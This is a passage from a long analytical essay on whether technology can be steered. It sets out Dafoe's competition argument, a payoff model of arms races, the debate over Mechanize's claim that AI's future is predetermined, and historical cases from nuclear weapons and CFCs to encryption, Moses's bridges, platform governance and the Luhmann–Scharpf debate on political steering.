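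Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, brought gunmaking under central control and let it dwindle. Dafoe says that Japan lost the technology, but this goes too far. The historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to scare off boar and deer. These were old-fashioned matchlocks, though, and were useless against the steamships and cannon that the American commodore Matthew Perry brought in July 1853 when he came to demand trade. Perry returned the next year with more ships. By 1868 the shogunate had fallen, and the new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry. The shoguns were free to restrain gunmaking only until a much stronger power took an interest in Japan, though that was more than two hundred years later.

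Dafoe also cites Britain's electricity supply. Many small local suppliers ran it, an arrangement that suited local democracy and lasted until it became too expensive. He dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already set up the body that built the national grid, so high costs can evidently bring about such a change without a war.

Dafoe explains why so many historians see choice everywhere by noting that scholars' methods tend to predict their conclusions. Those who study a single invention through letters and interviews find people arguing over rival designs, and nothing that made the winner inevitable. Those who compare whole societies over centuries find trends that nobody seems able to stop. He compares this to a disagreement among scientists who study waves. They can see wind and thrown stones make ripples, so a colleague who says that the Moon moves the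 sea sounds like a crank, even though the Moon does cause the tides.

Competition is hard to observe directly because wars and bankruptcies are rare and people act to avoid them. A government may buy a weapon to avoid losing a war, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid a crash. Anyone watching officials make that decision sees only their arguments. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a government that arms itself out of fear acts much like one that wants prestige.

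Milner and Solstad tested part of this argument in *Technological Change and the International System*, which follows twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, through nearly 160 countries and almost two centuries. Established industries at home usually resist new technology, and Milner and Solstad argue that leaders override this resistance when they fear foreign rivals. Countries did adopt technology faster when power was spread among more states than when a few dominated. The data include more than 90,000 observations but only a few independent episodes, because all countries share the same international system at any given time. If the pressure to adopt depends on the balance of power, then it can change.

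### The race as a payoff table

In a race, each rival presses on because holding back alone would leave it worse off than if all held back together. Suppose two states, A and B, could each build a new weapon. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing on and 3 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by holding back. So A presses on either way, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back, even if neither is greedy or badly informed.

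Now suppose a state that presses on alone suffers a penalty p, such as sanctions, so its payoff falls from 4 to 4 − p. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 3q on average, and pressing on is worth (4 − p)q + (1 − q). Holding back is at least as good when pq ≥ 1. With a penalty of 2, this requires A to think B is at least 50% likely to hold back. If inspectors would catch only half of all breaches, the expected penalty drops to 1, and A would have to be certain that B would hold back.

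Restraint is easier when an existing technology does nearly the same job, because pressing on alone might then be worth 2 instead of 4. It is also easier when the advantage takes decades to arrive, because rivals have time to notice and respond. More rivals make restraint harder. If each of ten is independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them will is about 60%.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can also restrain each other without a treaty. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs competed with one another, but they kept prices above the competitive level by punishing price cuts.

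### The Mechanize essay

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, applied determinism to AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put up barriers.

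Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were normal in science and that single ones needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

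Barnett and colleagues' next premise is that isolated societies converge on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like Europeans, had irrigated fields, street grids, taxes, a hereditary nobility and a form of money, despite more than 10,000 years of separation. The paper's authors infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that work like cameras.

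The most important premise for governance is that nobody manages to forgo a technology that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could replace it. As evidence for the premise, they point to nuclear weapons, Britain's ban on exporting machinery, American controls on encryption, and the failure of Catholic rulers to control the printing press. They argue that AI offers an advantage in almost every kind of work, and that tools that merely help workers will lose to machines that replace them, because a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in each room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended.

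### How well the premises hold up

Simultaneous invention shows that few inventors are indispensable. If Bell had never lived, people would have had telephones at about the same time. But a government that wants to stop a technology changes the conditions for all inventors rather than removing one. A list of double inventions doesn't test whether that works, particularly when nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult.

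The fullest reply is *Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, an entrepreneur whose company builds AI for individual users. Drago uses the wheel to argue against the claim of convergence. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and the Maya built long paved causeways, one of them over sixty miles, yet neither used carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them, but Drago points out that porters could have used wheelbarrows. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for predicting astronomical events in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again for well over a thousand years. The Mechanize essay also lists the use of zero by both the Spanish and the peoples of Mexico as a similarity, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the Spanish had learned it from the Arabs, who had it from India.

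Much of the premise still holds. Farming, writing and states did arise separately in several places, and some inventions can't come before others. But the stronger claim does not hold that there is often only one efficient solution, which every society will reach at a given stage.

Drago's best example against the remaining premise is renewable energy. Wind and solar power were once far more expensive than coal, but governments subsidized them, production grew, and costs fell until the subsidies mattered much less. Drago says renewables make up nearly half of electricity production, but that is closer to their share of generating capacity. They produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. Still, people created this substitute on purpose, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a given that determines whether restraint is possible.

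Drago also calls the thesis unfalsifiable. If a society gives up a technology, a determinist can always say that the technology wasn't decisive or that not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues do something like this with human cloning, which they set aside because its benefits would take decades to arrive. The charge is fair against the essay as written, but the idea could still be tested if someone rated how large and how quick a technology's advantage is before looking at what states did about it.

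Both sides stand to gain from persuading readers. Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for engineers, and Drago asks why anyone would need to recruit for an inevitable outcome. The obvious answer is that Mechanize wants to be the one to bring it about, which is also what Barnett and colleagues say.

### What "inevitable" leaves open

Barnett and colleagues grant that people can delay or regulate a technology, but claim that it will come eventually. From this they quickly conclude that there is little point in resisting. But a person can accept that a technology will come and still care a great deal about when it arrives, in what form, and who controls it.

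*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who mostly accepts technological determinism, uses the British Empire to argue that an inevitable outcome can arrive in very different ways. In its account, the American colonies, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent sooner or later, but America fought a war for it, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay adds that such an outcome can also be long delayed, just as some of the world's water has been ice for a million years instead of reaching the bottom of the sea.

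Nuclear weapons show how much such details can matter. Once physicists had split uranium in 1938, somebody was very likely to build a bomb, but it mattered which side in the Second World War had it first and what people did with the weapons afterwards. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, a decision that a theory of which weapons exist couldn't have predicted.

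However, choosing the order of inventions is hard. Dafoe gives the example of seat belts, which people could have developed before fast cars. To do this deliberately, someone has to find two workable paths that others aren't already following, then foresee where each one leads. Investors pay well just to know about such paths. The Apollo programme, which Drago cites, shows that governments can bring a technology forward at great expense, but getting every rival to leave a technology alone is harder than funding one.

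The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the Mechanize argument treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. Institutions can change the numbers in the payoff table, but whether they have done so must be judged case by case.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. In 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Today there are nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, five states kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Making the explosive material takes large plants that are difficult to hide. The United States offered allies its protection, and in the 1970s it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes.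 South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Barnett and colleagues say that many countries developed nuclear weapons, but only nine of more than 190 have them. That is few for such powerful weapons, and dozens more countries could have afforded them. Their argument is stronger for the great powers, none of which has disarmed, although the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though it never had full control of them. Russia has since invaded it twice, which may make other governments less willing to give up their own weapons.

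The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969. It already had nuclear weapons, and President Nixon's advisers worried that poorer states could afford to copy its germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote after moving to America that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

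In the payoff table, a state that expects no penalty and doesn't trust its rival should behave this way. The table is worse at explaining why the United States stayed out when it had no way to check on its rival. The most likely reason is that the United States had another way to deter an attack, which changed its payoffs. The Soviet programme also gave Moscow no visible advantage, which is evidence against the idea that states that abstain always lose out to their rivals.

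### Cloning and the ozone layer

Scottish researchers produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it by 84 votes to 34. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. The technique is within reach, since Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. But Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning is a weak test of restraint. At that success rate, cloning people would mean a great many failed pregnancies, most people who want a child can have one in other ways, and cloned soldiers would take twenty years to grow up. Bans can also fail against a single determined laboratory. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a court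 sent him to prison only after they were born.

The Mechanize essay doesn't mention the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first agreed to halve production by about the end of the century, and later to phase it out completely in rich countries by 1996. A few large chemical companies made most of the gases and could sell the replacements. One of them, the American company DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Production of the gases covered by the treaty has since fallen by about 99%.

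There was cheating under this treaty too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and researchers later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The treaty passes the test of direction well. It also passes the test of lasting effect, though many of the replacement gases warm the climate strongly, so governments had to agree on further cuts in 2016.

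A determinist could accept all of this, because CFCs never offered anyone an overwhelming advantage. But they were cheap, useful and profitable, and each company had a strong incentive to let others bear the cost of stopping.

### Machinery and encryption

Parliament passed the main bans on exporting textile machinery from 1774 onwards, although Barnett and colleagues date Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery to the early nineteenth century. Parliament had already forbidden skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for America in 1789 having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Smugglers also shipped machines abroad in pieces or under false labels. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and repealed the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

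The ban didn't confine the industry to Britain, but it may have delayed American mills, which started about twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened the first water-powered cotton mill in England. America also lacked skilled mechanics, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the ban caused.

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that gave ordinary people encryption that governments could not easily break, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges, although Barnett and colleagues say that it prosecuted developers. During the investigation, his supporters printed PGP's code as a book, which they could legally export. The government also promoted the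 Clipper chip, announced in 1993, which encrypted calls while letting officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it.

The controls did change what companies sold. Browsers for export used 40-bit keys, while the American versions could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so the longer key takes about 3 × 10^26 times as much work to break this way. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computers. American companies complained that foreign rivals would take their customers, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions. The policy had failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and the weak ciphers stayed in a lot of software. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using them, which made Americans less safe.

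### What the cases have in common

| Technology | Substitute | Ease of checking | Possible producers | Speed of advantage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partial: an ally's protection | Fairly good | States with large plants | Immediate | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for great powers | Poor | States with good laboratories | Uncertain | Most states abstained; the Soviet Union cheated |
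| Human cloning | Other ways of having children | Poor | Specialist laboratories | Decades | No confirmed birth |
| CFCs | Good, within a few years | Good, from air samples | A few large companies, then more | Small | Production down about 99% |
| Textile machinery | Hand spinning, at a higher cost | Poor | Skilled mechanics | A few years | Spread abroad |
| Strong encryption | Only weak encryption | Very poor | Any good programmer | Immediate | Spread worldwide |

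Six famous cases can't establish a law, and several of the ratings are matters of judgement. Substitutes clearly help, as Barnett and colleagues say. Yet states have contained nuclear weapons far better than encryption, although both gave an immediate advantage and neither had a full substitute. A uranium enrichment plant is large, expensive and visible, whereas anyone can copy a program for free. Similarly, *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) reports that, in research on the spread of 130 technologies, smaller and simpler ones generally spread faster.

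Competition explains why the great powers kept their nuclear weapons and why Britain couldn't keep its machines from other countries, but not why Sweden, South Korea and dozens of other capable states have no nuclear weapons. None of these cases shows a great power permanently giving up a decisive weapon while a rival kept one, and anyone who proposes that kind of restraint is asking for something new.

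Governments can also change the conditions in the table. DuPont cut back its search for CFC replacements in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and stepped it up again once limits were coming. The negotiators at Montreal made it costly to stay outside the treaty, and their successors paid poorer countries to join.

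## The case that owners and lawmakers decide

The officials who wrote trade penalties into the Montreal Protocol could have written a weaker treaty. Supporters of the third account think most systems that seem to drift also result from choices that people could have made differently. Somebody designed the product, somebody decided how it would make money, and legislators passed laws to govern it or declined to. On this view, apparent drift is the sum of choices that a historian could trace to particular people.

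Taken literally, that claim is too weak. The segregated board in Schelling's model also results from identifiable choices, yet no household chose segregation. The account works only if a few choices mattered far more than the rest and the people who made them had a workable alternative.

### Politics built into things

The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", that people can build an advantage over others into a machine or a road. In one of his examples, Cyrus McCormick II, who owned a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines, spent about $500,000 in the mid-1880s on pneumatic iron-moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The castings were worse than before and cost more. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then he had broken the skilled moulders' union.

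Winner thought such outcomes could occur without anyone planning them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Nobody planned this, but Winner thought that in such cases the deck had been "stacked long in advance to favor certain social interests".

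The evidence for Winner's most famous example is much weaker. Robert Moses, who ran the building of parks and roads around New York for decades, put some 200 low bridges over his Long Island parkways. Winner wrote that Moses made them too low for buses to keep poor and black people away from places such as Jones Beach. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, recalled the instruction to build them low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the motive.

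Joerges objects that American parkways excluded buses and lorries anyway, under a rule that went back to nineteenth-century carriage drives. People without cars could also take the railway or the ordinary roads that ran beside the parkways. Jones Beach stayed mostly white, but possibly for reasons other than the bridges. In 1951 Moses blamed an 80-cent fare for sending low-income families to Coney Island instead. Joerges concludes that rules about who may use a road matter more than the shape of its bridges. Even then, somebody would have decided who could use the parkways, since officials made the rule against buses.

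The ban on buses weakens Winner's story less than Joerges suggests. Shapiro told Caro that Moses wanted low bridges as well as a ban because a later legislature could repeal the ban but would find it hard to change the bridges. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared bridges on one of Moses's Long Island parkways with those on older parkways north of the city, and found that Moses's were more than a foot lower on average. The intention is therefore plausible, though the evidence for it depends heavily on one colleague's memory. The effect is much more doubtful, because Winner gave no evidence of how many people the bridges kept out. He kept the story in a later preface, reposted as *A Baleia e o Reator*, but there he places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that is open to buses. McCormick's machines are a better example of his thesis.

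### Who settled the form of the bicycle

Customers and bystanders, as well as makers, can shape a technology. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how the bicycle got its modern form. Early riders sat above an enormous front wheel. This suited "young men of means and nerve", who rode for sport, but custom kept women on tricycles, and many other people were afraid of falling. Makers tried one design after another to suit these other customers. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the development of the "safety bicycle" as a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898. By the end of it, everyone took low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted.

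John Dunlop offered the air tyre as a solution to vibration. Sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers considered the tyre a monstrosity, and messenger boys laughed at it. Then riders using it beat everyone else on the racing track. Soon all serious racers used it, and the public accepted it too. Pinch and Bijker point out that this outcome was not inevitable, since people could have decided that speed on a track was not what mattered in a bicycle.

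A determinist could fairly cite the same story as evidence. Once one racer had air tyres, the others had to fit them or lose. Dafoe makes the same argument about rival states. After cyclists chose what to compete for, competition determined which tyre they used.

Some groups also have much more influence than others. Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) criticizes Pinch and Bijker's approach for neglecting these differences and draws on political economy to correct it. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of refrigerators, which could have burned gas, but the electric power industry had enough influence over consumers' choices to make electric motors standard.

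### Code and business models

Software gives its owners unusual power because a few programmers can change the rules for millions of people overnight. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, called computer code a regulator. The internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying who sent it or what it contains, which made early users hard to police. Lessig argued that programmers could change this by adding a layer that identified everyone, though many people took the freedom to be part of the internet's nature. He said much would depend on how that layer was designed.

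A website that is allowed to admit only adults could check visitors' ages with one of two kinds of digital certificate. One would prove only that a visitor is over 18, while the other would also reveal the visitor's name, address and citizenship. Both would keep children out. If government doesn't intervene, private interests alone choose between them, and Lessig thought companies would build the more private one only if customers or the law demanded it.

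Shoshana Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), argues that the decisive choice is how a company earns its money. In her account, Google first treated records of people's searches as waste, then used them to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash of 2001, with investors pressing for revenue, it began using them to match advertisements to users. Revenue rose from $86 million that year to $3.2 billion in 2004. In 2009, when people learned that Google kept search histories indefinitely, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that search engines do retain such information for some time. Zuboff objects that he presented a business decision as an inherent feature of search engines.

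Zuboff uses the Aware Home, a "smart home" project from 2000, to show that the data could have gone elsewhere (LPE Project's *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense* also discusses it). The project's designers meant the occupants to keep the data their house collected. But it was a research project that didn't have to make a profit, so it shows that the technology allowed another arrangement, not that a company could have stayed in business that way.

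### Talk of inevitability

Calling a result inevitable can excuse the people who chose it. Kate Devlin (2026), a professor at King's College London, writes in *Down with AI doom* that technological determinism "glosses over the human decisions and power structures involved". Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the huge scale of today's AI systems reflects a strategy a few companies share, not a requirement of efficiency.

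Such talk may also discourage resistance. MIT Technology Review warned in 1998 that trends would probably become inescapable if everyone thought they were. This is the reverse of Merton's example, in which Marx's forecast helped prevent what it predicted.

However, people don't always respond to predictions by giving up. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an outside force acting on Americans. But Sanders also called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. He evidently thinks lawmakers can decide who gains from AI even if they can't stop it.

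In a British survey by Devlin's own institute, 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. If they are right, the word "choice" needs qualifying, because most of the public did not choose how AI spread, though somebody else may have.

### What owners and legislatures can change

A platform's owner can alter its software and terms of use directly. A legislature can alter the conditions under which the owner does business.

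| Lever | Holder | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rules | Owner | Which posts people see first | Facebook favoured posts from friends and family from 2018 |
| Defaults | Owner | What happens if a user does nothing | Apple required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people from 2021 |
| Account removal | Owner | Who may post | Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021 |
| Data access | Owner | What outsiders can study or build | Twitter ended most free access to its data in 2023 |
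| Pricing | Owner | What users pay for | Twitter sold verification badges for $8 a month from November 2022 |
| Liability | Legislature | Whom people can sue | Congress shielded websites in 1996 |
| Ownership | Legislature | Who may control a company | Congress ordered the sale of TikTok's US business in 2024 |
| Licensing | Legislature | Who may operate | American radio stations need a licence, but websites do not |

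Congress changed the liability of online services after a New York court ruled against one of them, Prodigy, in 1995. The court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory posts, partly because the company removed other offensive messages. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996, removed that reason. It protected websites from most lawsuits over what users wrote and from liability for taking material down in good faith. Its stated aims were to keep the internet market unregulated and to encourage tools for filtering out material unsuitable for children.

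Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. He told advertisers that he wanted a common digital town square where people with many different beliefs could debate without violence. Within a month he had dismissed about half the staff and restored Trump's account. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's posts by a thousand, after President Biden's Super Bowl post drew more views than Musk's.

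On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers on Facebook and Instagram in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. He said that he wanted to restore free expression, that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, and that Meta's systems removed too many harmless posts.

The sale of TikTok took longer. In April 2024 Congress gave its Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business or face a ban. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after returning to office. NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* reported on 19 December 2025 that TikTok had signed a deal, and a group including Oracle and the investment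 firm Silver Lake took control in January 2026. That August the White House lifted a ban on TikTok on government devices, citing the change of ownership, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026).

### Pulling a lever and getting the result

We know who made all four decisions, when they made them and what reasons they gave, but critics of this account object that the power to make a decision does not bring control over its outcome. Judges, for example, did much to determine how far Section 230 reached. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that it protected America Online even if the company had known about defamatory posts and been slow to remove them. The legislators who passed the law in 1996 could hardly have been aiming at today's social media feeds, which did not exist. Also in 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the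 Act's main restrictions on indecent material online, which had been far more controversial than Section 230.

Musk's $8 badge went wrong much faster. Until then, a badge had meant Twitter had checked the account holder's identity. Within two days of the launch, impostors were buying badges, and one posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales and brought the badge back a month later with more checks.

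Meta came closer to what it wanted. It reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent posts became slightly more common. However, Meta was assessing its own work. It had also loosened several rules at once, so we can learn little from these figures about the effect of dropping fact-checkers.

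The law clearly changed who owns TikTok, but its effect on Chinese influence is harder to judge. In *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick, Bode and Gellis note that ByteDance kept 19.9% of the company and that users kept the same app. The law caps a foreign adversary's stake at 20%. ByteDance also licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which promised to retrain it on American users' data. Since the public never had a good measure of Chinese influence over the feed, outsiders can't easily tell whether that influence has fallen.

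### Owners under pressure

Another objection is that rivals, users and advertisers constrain owners. In July 2023 Musk said that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Meta estimated that Apple's new default on tracking would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Politicians can apply pressure too. Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking two weeks before Trump, who had threatened him with prison, returned to office. Trump answered "probably" when a reporter asked whether his threats had caused the change.

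Zuboff's theory partly supports this objection. She insists that the business model she attacks is "not inevitable", but also writes that it is "compelled by economic imperatives". If rivals would overtake any company that stopped collecting data, replacing a chief executive would change little, while a law that bound all the companies could change a great deal. Her argument therefore gives lawmakers a larger role than owners.

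Still, some owners can do much of what they want despite pressure. Musk kept most of his policies even though advertisers made them expensive. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him. A manager without a fortune or a controlling stake would have had far less freedom to do what either man did.

### Responsibility without control

Supporters of the third account can answer both objections by arguing that responsibility requires only foreseeable influence. A driver who speeds past a school does not control whether a child runs into the road, but is still to blame for the risk. In a 1998 paper about their search engine, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted that advertising-funded search engines would be biased towards advertisers and against users. Investors later pressed them for revenue, but Brin and Page had foreseen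 the bias of the business model they adopted.

This reply gives better grounds for assigning blame than for believing that anyone can steer the outcome. People can be responsible for making a harm more likely even if they can't bring about the result they want. How responsible they are also depends on what they could have known and how much influence they had. One of Schelling's households barely affects the map, while a single change to Facebook's ranking rules reaches billions of people. Congress could not have foreseen those rules in 1996, but later Congresses knew about them and chose to leave most of Section 230 in place.

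## The case for partial steering

Supporters of partial steering expect those who govern to make many mistakes, so they put most of their hope in later corrections, such as the changes that later Congresses could have made to Section 230. They ask what would help those who govern notice and fix their mistakes in time.

### Small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper opposed what he called utopian engineering, in which rulers rebuild a whole society to a plan. He preferred piecemeal engineering, in which a government changes one institution, looks at what happens and adjusts. His examples included health insurance and arbitration courts, so a single change could be fairly large.

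Popper thought that a ruler who changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding a society also hurts people, and a ruler committed to the plan will treat their complaints as obstruction, even though complaints are some of the best evidence of a mistake. A 1951 review, *The Politics of Democracy*, quotes his warning that such a plan "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Popper advised governments to fight particular evils, because people agree more readily about what is intolerable than about what is ideal.

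Britain introduced unemployment insurance in roughly this way. The National Insurance Act of 1911 covered about 2.25 million workers in a few trades, such as shipbuilding and construction. The scheme built up a surplus, and in 1920 Parliament extended it to most manual workers. A slump followed almost at once, and by the middle of 1921 the fund had spent its surplus and was borrowing. Officials had learned from the trial how to run an insurance scheme, but not how it would cope with a slump, because unemployment had been low for most of the trial. They kept insurance and spent the next decade revising the rules.

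The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most officials already worked by small steps and had good reason to. *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) gives the example of an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. He could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, decide how much of one he would give up for another, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. A real administrator aims to keep prices level, considers perhaps one or two other goals, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and expects to try again later.

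An administrator who ignores most values will overlook some harms. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom answered that every important interest has a watchdog. If one agency forgets small savers, someone who represents them will object, and the resulting bargaining will take in more values than one analyst could. This is the weakest part of his argument, because some interests have rich and well-organized watchdogs and others have none. Lindblom himself argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in this bargaining.

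Critics also said that small steps favour whatever already exists. Lindblom replied in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can alter more than a rare big reform. Cutting an amount by 10% a year for ten years leaves about 35% of it. But some changes can't be made in stages. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right early on 3 September 1967, because moving some vehicles before others would have risked head-on collisions.

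### Luhmann against Scharpf

Popper and Lindblom both assumed that a government can learn how its measures affect society and then improve those measures. In the 1980s the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that politics cannot direct the rest of society at all. He thought modern society had split into systems, such as law, the economy and politics, which each deal with the world through a single distinction. The distinction is between legal and illegal in law, between paying and not paying in the economy, and between government and opposition in politics.

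If a parliament taxes carbon to protect the climate, the economy, in Luhmann's terms, registers only a new cost. Companies may cut their emissions, but they may also raise prices, move abroad or look for ways to avoid the tax, depending on what pays. Luhmann called such an effect "irritation", meaning that politics can disturb the economy but can't pass on its purpose. According to Mayntz and Scharpf's lecture *Politische Steuerung* (2005), he compared economic policy to the rain dance of the Hopi.

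In *Politische Steuerung* (reprinted in 2020), Luhmann wrote that it makes little sense to ask whether anyone can steer a whole society or economy, and he thought this was the only reason the answer is certainly no.

In a debate with Luhmann in Darmstadt in September 1988, Fritz Scharpf said that if Luhmann was right, it was surprising how much worked. Oil companies had protested against unleaded petrol, but they sold it once environmental policy required it. German schools had introduced the "new mathematics" when politicians told them to, and later dropped it. Scharpf granted that failures outnumbered successes, but he thought a theory of steering should explain the successes too.

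Scharpf's explanation was that governments deal with organizations, which have to understand more than one system. A company employs lawyers as well as accountants, and a large research institute may have both a scientific and a commercial director. A minister can guess how currency speculators will respond to a decision without being one. Ministries, companies and unions can therefore anticipate one another's moves and negotiate. Scharpf thought steering today usually comes from such groups, since no single actor has enough power.

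Scharpf complained that Luhmann never made clear how steering differs from influence. Luhmann could have called the case of unleaded petrol mere influence, but the industry did what the law was meant to make it do. If that doesn't count as steering, the dispute is mostly about a word. Luhmann's argument is more useful as a warning that people will translate a policy into their own terms, as the buyers of Musk's $8 badges did.

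In Scharpf's account, organizations that depend on public money or legal protection are easier to steer than scattered individuals. But well-organized groups can also block policies. Renate Mayntz found that much of the resistance to reform in German health care came from such groups rather than from any barrier to communication. Steering also fails when competition extends beyond the regulator's authority. Scharpf later gave the example of child labour in the United States. In the early twentieth century, a state that banned it exposed its factories to cheaper rivals in other states, and the Supreme Court wouldn't let the state keep their goods out. Congress passed a national law in 1916, but the Court struck it down two years later, and Congress didn't pass a lasting one until 1938.

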